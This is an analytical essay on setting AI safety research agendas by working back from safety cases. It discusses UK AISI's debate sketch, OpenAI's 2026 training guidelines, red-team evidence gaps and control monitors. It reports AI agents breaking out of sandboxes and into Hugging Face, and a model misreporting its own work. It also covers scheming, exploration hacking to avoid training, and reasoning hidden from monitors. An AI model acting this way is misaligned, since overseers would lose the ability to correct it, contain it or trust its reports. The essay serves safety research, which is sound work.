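# Setting AI safety research agendas by working back from required safety claims

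## Safety claims, missing evidence and the ways to choose research

An AI safety research agenda is a list of questions, usually in some order, that a laboratory, government institute or charity plans to fund. There are far more candidate projects than the budget will cover. The research is supposed to lead to an argument that some AI system is safe, but nobody can yet complete that argument for the most capable systems. One way to choose projects, called backward chaining, is to write out as much of the argument as possible first and then fund research on whatever it lacks. Others build on the methods and data they already have, follow a question that interests them, or score problems against each other and fund the highest-scoring ones.

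A lack of evidence has already delayed work at OpenAI. In August 2026 the company put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. It first wanted to run smaller experiments, check its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Alignment here means that the model reliably acts as its developers intend. In November the company wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it still could not fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during training it depended heavily on security and on sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments.

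Many different experiments could count as "more evidence of alignment". Choosing among them requires knowing which claim the evidence is meant to support and how it would support it.

### What a safety case is

A safety case lays out, step by step, the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system will be safe in one stated deployment context. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and carmakers, hospitals and the managers of high-rise buildings have since adopted it. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, set out its plans for safety cases in 2024. Its *Safety cases at AISI* takes its definition from a Ministry of Defence standard, which ties the case to a given application in a given environment. A model that answers questions in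 a chat window would therefore need a different safety case if it were given a company's passwords and access to its servers.

The top claim is the statement that the whole argument has to support. Premises are the lower-level claims it depends on. Engineers often draw these arguments as boxes. In the Claims, Arguments, Evidence notation, a claim box holds a statement that could be true or false, an evidence box holds evidence such as a test result or a proof, and an argument box explains why the evidence bears on the claim. The following invented case is for a coding assistant that works inside a company's own network. The red team in it is a group of people whose job is to defeat the safeguards.

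| Box | Contents |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | While a monitor reads every change the assistant proposes, the assistant will not get sabotaged code into the product. |
| Argument | The monitor catches the best sabotage the red team can devise, and the model cannot devise better. |
| Evidence | Results of an exercise in which the monitor caught every one of the red team's attempts. |
| Evidence | (blank) |

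The blank is in the second half of the argument. Nobody in this story has compared the model's ability to sabotage with the red team's, so one of the premises lacks adequate evidence, which is called an evidence gap. A safety case sketch is a draft that leaves such gaps visible and guesses at some of its details. UK AISI made the point more generally in its 2024 statement that a red team's failure counts in favour of safety only if there is some positive reason to think the team was capable and motivated enough to succeed.

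Safety cases can easily leave out the argument that connects a claim to its evidence. Feakins and colleagues object to one published AI safety case in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. This is a flaw in the reasoning for someone approving a system, and a worse problem for someone choosing research. Removing the argument row from the table also removes the blank, so the claim rests on a perfect red-team result and there seems to be nothing left to study.

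UK AISI was unsure how much formal structure AI safety cases should have. It thought the notations suited incomplete arguments, but expected most of the crucial details to rest on scientific debate about experiments and their results. That seems right, because the notations help people notice that a comparison is missing but don't help them work out how to measure a model's ability to carry out sabotage when the model might hide it.

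### Working backwards, and three other ways to choose

The term "backward chaining" comes from problem solving and from rule-based AI programs such as Mycin, which Stanford researchers built in the early 1970s to identify the bacteria behind severe infections. Such a program has a set of if-then rules. It starts from a hypothesis, finds a rule whose "then" part matches it, and makes that rule's "if" part the new goal. It repeats this until it reaches facts that it has or can ask for.

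Applied to research, the top claim is the first goal. One asks what would have to be shown for it to hold, asks the same about each answer, and goes on until every branch ends either in evidence or in a blank. The blanks are the candidate projects. In the coding example there is one, a study of how well the model can devise sabotage when somebody pushes it to do its best. (Planners have a relative of this method, backcasting, which works back from a desired future instead of from a claim.)

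Unlike Mycin, which had its rules from the start, a researcher also has to invent the rules, meaning the arguments that connect premises to claims. If an argument is bad, the list of projects it generates will be bad too.

Bottom-up research, another way to choose projects, starts from the methods, data and results already at hand. In the coding assistant example, the people who ran the red-team exercise have a working monitor and transcripts of attempted sabotage, so an obvious next project is to use those transcripts to train a monitor that takes less compute to run. They could start right away and would probably get a result.

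Curiosity-driven research starts from something a researcher wants to understand, whatever its use. Suppose someone reading the transcripts notices that the model writes more careful code whenever a comment mentions an audit, and wants to know how a model comes to tell a test from ordinary work. They can study this even if no safety argument depends on the answer. The answer might still be useful, since OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that developers track whether their models recognise tests, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

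Neither bottom-up nor curiosity-driven researchers derive their projects from a goal, so people tend to group the two approaches together. They differ in what happens when the available tools cannot answer the question. A curiosity-driven researcher may then spend a year building a new tool, whereas a bottom-up researcher keeps the same tools and changes the question.

The remaining method, ITN, ranks problems by importance (how much is at stake), tractability (how much extra work would help) and neglectedness (how few people already work on them). A funder using it compares whole problems and doesn't need a particular safety case in mind. For example, the funder might compare sabotage by coding assistants, theft of model weights, and mistakes by the people whose judgements train the models. If it found that hardly anyone was working on those mistakes, it might pay for a study of which questions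 human judges consistently get wrong.

That project has no place in the table above, but it does have one in a different argument. UK AISI's alignment team listed systematic human error among its open problems after sketching a safety case for debate, a training method in which human judges settle disputed points. So two methods of choosing research can lead to the same project, but teams using them would run it differently. The team working back from a claim needs to know only whether human error breaks its argument, and can stop when it finds out.

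### From approving systems to choosing research

Safety cases began as documents for people who must decide whether to approve something. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommended them to AI developers for use in both self-regulation and government regulation. By then, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had included them in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the safeguards it must have at each level of risk.

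Safety cases began to shape research because nobody could write the important ones. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that the cleanest argument that a current model would not cause a catastrophe was probably that it lacked the ability. A developer can support this argument with tests. The argument no longer works once a model has sophisticated strategic abilities, and Anthropic admitted that it was not yet obvious how to make a case that ruled out some of the resulting threats.

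In a statement the same year, UK AISI wrote that full safety cases were not yet possible for models much more advanced than those of the day, because anyone writing one would have to assume the results of future experiments or the arrival of new methods. It proposed to write sketches anyway, focusing on loss of control and autonomy. It did not expect the sketches to provide high confidence, but intended them to map the uncertainties, open problems and current techniques, and so inform decisions about where more research effort should go.

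The Institute also wanted the sketches to be detailed, even where that meant guessing. Its example was a case that relies on a red team to test the controls around a model. The sketch should specify the deployment environment, the control mechanisms and the limits on the red team, such as whether it may keep refining its attempts to get round the model's restrictions. A reader can look for flaws more easily in a detailed sketch than in a high-level argument. The Institute accepted that a detailed sketch would apply to fewer systems.

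Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Safety Cases* that safety cases can help demonstrate safety to decision-makers, and they also set out open research questions. One of these, which Feakins and colleagues quote, is how far current training pipelines give models an incentive to deceive.

In May 2025 UK AISI's alignment team based its own research agenda on the sketches. It planned to break proposals for aligning AI into sketches with the holes left open, then work with other researchers to fill the holes. The team reasoned that the usefulness of a piece of alignment research depends on what everyone else is doing. A theoretical training protocol, for instance, is no use until somebody finds an efficient way to run it. These dependencies are hard to spot, and researchers who cannot tell which problem most needs solving next end up on problems that are "theoretically appealing or empirically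 tractable", while other problems that the overall argument needs are neglected. The team also hoped that a precisely stated hole would look like an ordinary problem in, say, complexity theory, so that an expert who had never worked on alignment could take it on.

Researchers in any field might plausibly neglect problems that are less fun to work on, but the team gave no count of neglected problems to show how serious this is in AI safety. The team's first results with the method are also modest. It acknowledged that the categories of problem identified by the debate sketch were not new, and claimed only that the sketch clarified exactly what needed solving and what researchers could assume while solving it.

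In the comments under the agenda, a member of the team wrote that drafting the sketch had made exploration hacking look like a larger fraction of the problem than before. (Exploration hacking is when a model avoids well-rewarded behaviour during training so that training does not reinforce it.) One person's revised priorities are thin evidence for the method, though they are the sort of change it should produce. In the same exchange, a reader who did not expect debate to work out was glad that the sketch had still led to subproblems that would be broadly useful, which is a mild point in favour of deriving lists of problems this way.

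Safety cases are now also being used for approval. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and set out guidelines for reviewing them. According to 卜's summary on a Chinese financial news site, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague who did not help write the case writes a dissent looking for flaws in it, the training team has to reply, and each senior reviewer can veto the run.

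There is good reason for the dissent, because a team that wants permission to train has an incentive to hide missing evidence that a team choosing research needs to see. The alignment researcher Ryan Greenblatt has complained that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues connect this to safety engineers' long-standing worry about "paper safety", where a document merely confirms what its writers wanted to do. They answer that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development. I think a sketch can be useful without doing that.

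A sketch of a safety argument can be useful without evidence from the whole of development, because its purpose is to show which evidence is missing. This does not entirely remove the worry, since someone attached to an approach can construct the argument so that the missing evidence is the kind they are skilled at producing.

Feakins and colleagues also complain that AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of release. A developer tests the finished model, finds nothing wrong and calls it safe, whereas an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design. If this description is fair, working back from a case that begins at release will produce many research projects on testing and few on how to train the model. UK AISI's alignment team avoids this problem because its safety case sketch is about a training method.

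### What would count as doing better

If two funders with equal budgets chose research by different methods, an evaluator could ask some years later which had missed fewer important problems, which had wasted less work, and which had learned earlier that a plan was failing.

A problem counts as missed if a safety claim turns out to depend on it and the funder paid for no work on it while there was time. Counting only missed problems favours whoever spreads money most widely, so the count means little without a count of wasted work. Work is wasted if no result it could have produced would have changed a safety claim or any later research. A negative result is often not waste. For example, a study showing that the model is better at sabotage than the red team would be valuable to the company because it would invalidate the argument in the table.

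Comparisons between ways of choosing research depend heavily on when the results are counted. A curiosity-driven project can look useless after two years and indispensable after ten, but a developer that expects far more capable models within two years may reasonably disregard the ten-year result. Funders also can't spend the same money again under a different method to see which does better. Real comparisons therefore have to rely on case histories, where people are tempted to credit a method with whatever happened to work.

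In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later wrote that the incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. Any safety case that did rely on sandboxing alone assumed that the sandbox would hold against the model inside it. Research should reveal that such an assumption is false before an attack on another company does. Backward chaining should be good at giving this early warning, because it states the assumption explicitly, so someone can ask for a test. But a bottom-up group that already had the tools for breaking sandboxes, and enjoyed using them, might have found the problem sooner.

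## Choosing the claim to work back from

A usable top claim specifies the system, the deployment context, the harm to exclude and the confidence required, whereas "This model is safe" is too vague to show a team what to study. Changing any of these four details changes the list of missing evidence, sometimes completely, so even a quick decision about them probably determines most of the team's research.

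### What the claim has to specify

In the hypothetical coding assistant example, a monitor reads every change the assistant proposes. If the safety claim covers one finished model, the company still needs to compare that model's ability to sabotage code with the red team's. That comparison covers only the first model if the claim extends to every model the company will install over the next three years. The company would then also need a way to predict how fast the ability to sabotage code will grow, or a monitor that works even against a model better at sabotage than the red team.

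Claims about training are awkward for a similar reason: the model changes while people collect evidence about it. These claims depend on how much a model's behaviour can shift between consecutive checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training).

The deployment context matters as much. In November 2026 OpenAI described three stages: research, in which staff train and test models inside sandboxes; internal deployment, in which employees use them for practical work; and external deployment. It relies heavily on sandboxes during the research stage, where it thinks frontier training should have no live internet access. As a model gets broader access, alignment and system-level controls become more important. For the same model, supporting a claim about research therefore mostly requires trying to break the sandbox, while supporting a claim about external deployment requires evidence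 of what the model does with a customer's files.

People also set different thresholds for harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Feakins and colleagues quote a definition from Joshua Clymer and colleagues that sets the threshold at "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths". They then ask about harm below such a threshold: if developers have given a model a slightly wrong goal and it misbehaves only sometimes, does this become a hazard only when the damage reaches billions of dollars, and who decides?

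The choice of claim affects what gets studied. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the damage was far less than hundreds of billions of dollars, so a claim that ruled out only severe harm could have stayed true throughout. OpenAI says its safeguards also address many lesser risks. That seems wise, because developers learn from smaller incidents how larger ones might happen.

The remaining choice is how much confidence to require, since Buhl and colleagues ask only that a system be "safe enough". If each attempt at sabotage independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, a red team therefore has to fail about 3/*p* times in a row. That means 300 failed attempts for a rate below 1%, 30,000 for one in ten thousand, and three million for one in a million. The calculation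 also assumes that the red team's attempts resemble the model's, which was the blank in the original table. Researchers can therefore work towards a claim that tolerates a 1% failure rate by running more tests, but for a rate of one in a million they need to find another kind of argument.

Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research cut a measure of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Tests built to provoke scheming probably overstate how often it happens in ordinary work. But if the rate there were 1%, an assistant handling a million tasks a day could still scheme ten thousand times a day, which a developer might accept if the tasks were spreadsheet work.

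Under British safety regulation, whoever owns a risk must reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". They may stop when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Feakins and colleagues recommend this rule for AI, while noting that the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinite. But if the severity really is infinite, no cost is disproportionate and the owner may never stop, so someone still has to choose a number at which to stop.

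### Backcasting, and whether it suits AI

A team also has to decide how far ahead to place its claim. Planners in energy and transport have faced a similar choice for decades. John Robinson named their method "backcasting" in *Energy Backcasting* (1982). Forecasters extended past trends in energy demand, and planners then built power stations to meet the forecasts, which helped make them come true. Robinson proposed instead choosing a desirable future, without claiming it was likely, then checking whether it was physically feasible and working out which policies would lead there.

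*Futures under Glass* (1990) sets out general steps for planners. They determine the purpose of the exercise, specify goals and constraints, describe the present system, and list the exogenous variables, which they have to take as given. They then build scenarios connecting the present to the endpoint and study the scenarios' impacts. If the impacts conflict with the goals, they go back and revise.

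In safety research, the goal is the top claim and the present system includes the evidence already at hand. Which variables are exogenous depends on who is setting the agenda. A government institute has to take the growth of AI capabilities as given, but a developer partly controls it. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" to meet its own safety standards. An institute and a developer could therefore start from the same claim and reach different research lists, because the developer can wait.

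Backcasting also differs from backward chaining when a premise turns out to be false. A planner whose goal requires more wind turbines can recommend building them, but a researcher whose safety argument assumes that models reveal their reasoning may find that they don't. The researcher then has to change either the model or the argument, because further study of the same models won't make the assumption true.

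Karl Dreborg's *Essence of Backcasting* (1996) lists five conditions under which backcasting suits a problem better than forecasting. Frontier AI meets some of them more fully than others.

1. The problem is complex and affects many sectors and levels of society. This is true of AI in general. It is less obviously true of one company deciding whether to continue one training run.
2. Marginal changes will not be enough. This is where people disagree most. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, as the blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, recounts from a *Wall Street Journal* report. So alignment does not automatically improve with each version. But OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base model, so it apparently thought more training of a familiar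 kind might be enough. This is weak evidence either way.
3. Dominant trends are part of the problem. Clearly met. OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as capabilities grow, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), and a forecast would take that growth as its starting point.
4. Much of the problem consists of externalities, costs that fall on outsiders and that markets handle badly. Also met. Hugging Face suffered from a failure in OpenAI's testing. OpenAI, for its part, says that pausing training put it at a competitive cost, and that it didn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.
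5. The time horizon is long enough to leave real scope for deliberate choice. Here the fit is poor. Energy backcasts commonly look 25 to 50 years ahead, whereas OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out.

Backcasting is still possible for AI, but the short horizon limits which endpoints are worth choosing. A plan that depends on training a new generation of specialists might suit an energy system but arrive too late for a model due in two years. Developers can gain some time by slowing down, as OpenAI did, though the pauses so far have lasted weeks or months.

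Dreborg also saw backcasting mainly as a way to discover options, rather than to justify conclusions. In AI safety research, deriving a project from a safety claim gives a reason to look into the project, but doesn't make the claim any more likely to be true.

Robinson's early version left most of the work to analysts. *Past and Future of Backcasting* (Jaco Quist and Philip Vergragt, 2006) describes a participatory version developed in the Netherlands since the early 1990s. The people affected help to analyse the problem and construct a vision of the future. Analysts and participants then work back from that vision, draw up an agenda, and try to get organisations to adopt it and act on it. The reasoning is that choosing a desirable future is partly a value judgement, and that people rarely carry out plans they had no part in.

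OpenAI's leaders say society should decide how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, but InfoCom notes that they don't say how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments might have. Wider participation could settle which harms the top claim should rule out, but it takes time, and a large group may agree only on a claim too vague to generate any research.

### A near endpoint and a distant one

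UK AISI's alignment team chose a distant endpoint for its debate sketch: an honest AI research agent slightly better than humans at the work. OpenAI's September 2026 proposal offers a near endpoint, namely what a developer should be able to show before continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run. A top claim that would fit the proposal is that, if the run continues to the next review, the model will not cause severe harm outside its sandbox, and staff will notice and stop it if it tries.

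The two endpoints lead to quite different research.

| Issue | Before a training run continues | Before relying on an honest, slightly superhuman research agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What training rewards | Find the tasks on which the model earned reward by cheating | Find a reward that favours honesty even when judges cannot check the answer |
| Whether results can mislead | Measure how often the model recognises a test | Find out whether a model could avoid showing certain behaviour throughout training |
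| What limits the damage | Attack the sandbox with the model now in training | Work out how many wrong results a research programme can tolerate |
| What happens later | Measure how much misbehaviour the live monitor misses | Find out whether honesty lasts when the agent's work changes |

OpenAI's own guidelines add to the list of near-term measures. The Indian Express reports that, to stop training from rewarding cheating, developers would clean up training tasks using both AI agents and manual review, and adjust the graders that assign rewards so they penalise models for exploiting the test environment. Automated graders would not see the model's chain of thought, its written step-by-step reasoning, because the model might learn to evade people monitoring it. Developers would also use checkpoints from frontier runs to attack their sandboxes and every service the model could access. They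 would store agents' transcripts where nobody can edit them later.

Some of this is engineering with known computing requirements. OpenAI's expanded monitoring uses an estimated 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers, according to Help Net Security, and the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. The open research question is how often the monitor misses something.

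Outside assessors have started on part of the near list too. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including Apollo Research, which is putting a team of six inside the company for four months. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will assess four claims about subversion, meaning models covertly working against their developers' intentions:

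- Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

These claims are specific enough to investigate in four months, which is one reason to choose near endpoints. They also depend on each other. If a model can plan subversion without leaving detectable reasoning, then clean evaluations and a clean record of internal use are much weaker evidence. A team working back from OpenAI's decision would want to know whether such planning is detectable before putting much trust in the other results.

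The near list also leaves a lot out. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment, internal or external. thezvi approves of them as an aspirational list but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. OpenAI concedes that such cases are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. A team that works back only from the next training run could get very good at building sandboxes without ever considering how to check research that no human understands.

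Work on that question can begin before the agent exists, but much of it is theoretical and slow, and developers may build the agent by some other method to which the theory doesn't apply. Some near-term work also supports long-term safety claims. For example, keeping graders from seeing the chain of thought helps with current monitoring and may also preserve a source of evidence that later safety arguments will need.

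### Starting from failure

Someone who works back from success can become attached to the first route they find. An alternative is to write down in detail how things would go wrong, then look for the step that is easiest to prevent.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo's argument for expecting danger from advanced AI is a convenient starting point. In his argument, developers build systems much more intelligent than humans. The systems pursue large-scale, long-term goals, because training rewards goal-directed behaviour and the goals sometimes grow in scope. These goals are not what people want, because human wishes are complicated and the tools for shaping an AI's goals are poor. The systems then gain control of humanity's future.

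A researcher looking for the weakest step would probably not pick the one that says people will build intelligent systems, since the economic incentives are so strong. The step about large-scale goals looks less certain. Training might reward goal-directedness because it helps with many tasks, so one project is to find valuable tasks where it doesn't help. Predicting data might be one. Another project is to stop goals from growing in scope when a system meets new situations. The next step raises the question of whether a system could be safe even if its goals are slightly wrong. These are separate routes to safety, whereas a sketch built around one training method tends to produce projects that all depend on that method.

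The same approach works on smaller incidents. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions during training and queried a public chatbot. Put simply, the agent tried an unintended way to finish its task, the network let the query out, and nobody stopped it in time. Better graders would interrupt this sequence at the first step, red teaming might have closed the gap, and an alert that automatically paused the run would have limited what followed. OpenAI's guidelines, published later that month, include all three. Its proposal uses the language of safety cases, but starting from recent failures would produce much of the same list.

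Disrupting one failure story closes only one route to the harm, while a safety claim rules out every route. If a story accounts for a fifth of the total risk, preventing it removes at most a fifth, and less if the same model would then fail in another way. Working back from a story is fine for someone who thinks disaster needs a particular chain of mistakes, but someone who expects almost any very capable system to go wrong unless there is a strong reason to think otherwise should still work back from success. The effort is also wasted if the story is wrong, for example if researchers prevent an AI from editing its own code but the harm would have started elsewhere.

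### Starting from hazards across the system's life

Safety engineers also start from what could go wrong, but try to list it systematically. Feakins and colleagues define a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Engineers first try to eliminate a hazard. If they can't, they make the harm less likely or less severe, and record the risk that remains.

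Feakins and colleagues object to more than the focus on release in what they call "alignment safety cases". AI researchers justify these documents by pointing to the record of safety cases in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, but Feakins and colleagues reply that this justification fails if researchers adopt the name without the methods. They criticise Hilton and colleagues for splitting the argument into parts such as a "pretraining safety case", because decisions at different stages affect one another. They also criticise the suggestion that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for low-capability systems, when one might expect a dangerous and opaque system to need a well-run organisation even more.

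The top-level goal in their own example is that the frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", with no deployment window specified. Below this goal they list two hazardous events: deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others, and the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The argument for each event covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

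The addition is most useful for the early stages of development. For weapons, the research list now starts with the data used for pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Feakins and colleagues assume that developers cannot remove every dangerous topic at that scale, so developers add training on human preferences, then further safeguards for requests that still get through. Training on human preferences can make a model more sycophantic, so whoever is responsible for the risk has to decide whether to accept that side effect. A team testing only whether the finished model gives weapons advice would have no reason to study sycophancy. The goal also covers decisions made before training, such as whether to develop an architecture that performs better but whose reasoning people can't read.

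But "does not lead to catastrophic impact" is too broad a claim to start from when choosing research. A team would still have to specify the system, the context and the confidence required before it could tell which evidence was missing. Listing hazards, like telling stories of failure, also misses any hazard nobody has thought of. OpenAI's proposal partly meets the criticism by calling for evidence during training. But its guidelines start at reinforcement learning, so they don't cover earlier decisions about pretraining data and architecture.

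### When models overtake the endpoint

The main error in choosing an endpoint is to pick a claim that model capabilities will outgrow before the research is done. Something like this happened to OpenAI in 2026, when evidence that its training and testing environments had contained weaker models stopped being much use. On 7 August, the company determined that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, and it applied its strictest controls to Astra and other cyber-related work. Later that month, Help Net Security reported that a significant number of training and testing jobs were still on hold until staff could upgrade the environments.

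A team can look for this error by writing down when it expects to have the evidence for its top claim and when it expects models to exceed the capabilities the claim assumes. If it expects the evidence later, the endpoint is too near or the research is too slow. A cruder sign is that people keep updating the model's name in the top claim while all the supporting evidence still comes from the previous model.

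Even a distant endpoint such as "slightly superhuman" AI rests on the assumption that abilities rise more or less together. A model could be far better than people at breaking into computers and still worse at judging a research result, so there may never be a period in which it is slightly superhuman at everything that matters.

The obvious remedy is to work back from several endpoints. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed an industry-wide version of this. InfoCom reports that companies would have to show adequate safeguards each time their models were about to cross a set capability limit. For the first limit, the criteria would focus on whether people can monitor the models. Altman and Brockman argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand, so on their view evidence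 of honesty alone would not be enough at the later limits.

They would set the limits partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. It is *e* raised to the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word or piece of a word that actually came next. A model that always split its probability equally among ten continuations, including the correct one, would score ten, and lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The second flaw is serious here because a model could become much more capable through better reasoning while its perplexity barely changed, and so overtake the endpoint without crossing the limit. The proposal combines perplexity with other evaluations, which would have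 to detect such a model.

Working back from several endpoints also takes more resources. Each endpoint needs its own sketch and people to keep it up to date, and if three endpoints have nothing in common, each gets only a third of the budget. Endpoints that share premises can share research. For example, one study of whether people can detect a model's hidden plans could inform the case for continuing a training run, OpenAI's proposed first limit, and probably the case for trusting a research agent. But if models stopped reasoning in a form that people can follow, that would weaken all three arguments at once.

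Work on the nearest endpoint is also likely to draw funding away from the others. When a training run is blocked, managers have an immediate reason to pay for a better sandbox. Research on how to trust an agent that doesn't exist yet rarely has a deadline, so a funder who wants both will probably have to set money aside for the research.

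## Breaking the claim down to find the missing evidence

UK AISI's alignment team has published one full example of deriving a research list from a safety claim. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau et al., 2025) starts with a claim about an AI research agent and breaks it down until it reaches claims that have no evidence. The agent works inside an AI company on AI research questions that would take a person 5 to 15 days. It is slightly better than humans at this work, so people cannot reliably tell whether its answers are right. The top claim is that the agent will not take actions that could lead to egregious harm, even though it is capable of them.

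The agent runs in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send in a question, leave the agent to work for perhaps 12 hours, take out something like a research paper, and reset the datacentre. A second copy of the model, which cannot run code, helps staff choose and design projects. That copy needs a separate argument, because it could do harm by persuading people.

Developers train the agent by debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. One AI debater answers a question, another attacks the answer, a judge decides who won, and training rewards the winner. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to software. The reviewing debater says that one function returns the wrong value. The coding debater traces through the function to defend it, the reviewer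 disputes a single step that calls a library, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the company runs a different version of the library. The judge can now settle the debate by looking up the version, without understanding the rest of the code. If debaters can expose any false step this way, telling the truth is the best way to win.

Buhl and colleagues rest the top claim on four others:

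1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game, meaning that neither debater could do much better by changing how it plays.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment, the agent's error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. An agent with that error rate cannot cause unacceptable outcomes in this datacentre.

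To support the claim about deployment, developers keep holding debates about the agent's work and training the agent on the results, so it still has the same incentive to be honest.

The claim about outcomes depends on how many bad actions the agent can take before the reset. Suppose, using invented numbers, that faking a research result without getting caught takes at least 50 bad actions, and that the agent takes 10,000 actions before the reset. An error rate of 0.1% allows about 10 bad actions, which is too few, while 1% allows about 100, which is more than enough. Buhl and colleagues treat the errors as if a hostile agent had chosen each one to do as much damage as possible. Their argument also requires that separate runs can't coordinate, since an agent could otherwise spread its sabotage over several of them.

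The argument also has a continuous version. Suppose each decision can do at most *h* of harm and the developers retrain the agent every *k* decisions. Over *T* decisions, the additional harm compared with a perfectly aligned agent grows no faster than *hk*√*T* + *hε′T*. Per decision, the first term shrinks as *T* grows, but the second stays at *hε′*. So retraining can limit the damage when the agent's work changes, but it can't remove errors that the debate game rewards. Most of the missing evidence concerns the two claims about training.

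### Exploration guarantees

To show that training has reached an equilibrium, Buhl and colleagues want a proof that good enough debaters can exist within realistic computing limits, and signs that further training brings little improvement. A developer could have both and still be wrong about the equilibrium, because progress may have stalled before training produced such debaters.

Exploration hacking is one way this can happen. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, samples several attempts at the same problem and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. As Jang, Falck and colleagues explain in *Exploration Hacking* (2026), identical attempts all earn the same reward, so there is nothing to reinforce. A debater that always avoids a certain winning counterargument therefore never learns to use it. Its rewards level off, just as they would if it had found the best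 strategy.

The first empty evidence box in the diagram is for the claim that exploration hacking is the main thing that could stop training from reaching the right equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues left it empty because the claim is "mostly a hunch". Training might instead get stuck on a mediocre strategy without any scheming. The model might also manipulate how training changes its weights (gradient hacking), though Buhl and colleagues set this aside by assuming that the agent is not extremely superhuman.

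In an October 2025 keynote, *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, Irving described a similar uncertainty about alignment as a whole. He didn't think anyone knew whether it is a security problem, where the model is an adversary, or a navigation problem, where developers have to steer training towards good behaviour. Exploration hacking matters much more if alignment is a security problem.

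Nobody knows how to produce the "exploration guarantees" named in the neighbouring evidence box. These would be evidence that the agent isn't passing up high rewards from strategies it hasn't tried. Buhl and colleagues call this a major gap and list some ideas. One is to hold one debater fixed and train its opponent further. If the fixed debater's reward barely falls, it probably wasn't exploration hacking, though the test is weaker if the opponent, a copy of the same model, avoids the same arguments. Another is to give a trusted model many tries at a problem and use its best answer to estimate how much reward the agent should have been able to find. Buhl and colleagues also strongly expect that new methods for looking inside models will be necessary.

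### Obfuscation, human judgement and stability

The claim that an equilibrium implies few errors is hard to test because nobody can check the agent's answers directly. Buhl and colleagues therefore introduce a hypothetical procedure, M, which explores every possible argument and counterargument and asks a judge about the end of every line. M would take far too much computation to run. A real debate follows only one line, but it can still be informative, just as a single game of Go between strong players gives evidence about which moves were good. The argument therefore requires that debate give nearly the same answers as M and that M's answers be true.

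Debate and M could disagree because of obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know there is a flaw somewhere but neither can find it. Suppose a dishonest debater says that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a fast test that the number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but showing which would mean factoring the number, and much of modern cryptography relies on that being infeasible. M would search every range and find a factor, but in an ordinary debate the opponent has to pick one range and will probably pick the wrong one. In 2020 Beth Barnes reported that obfuscated arguments had appeared in debate experiments. Buhl and colleagues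 relied on a forthcoming debate protocol to deal with them.

M itself might also give false answers. A researcher may know from long experience that a project will fail but be unable to justify this in steps a judge can follow. A debater could also use a word in different senses in different parts of an argument, and a judge who sees only the end of each line of reasoning would miss it.

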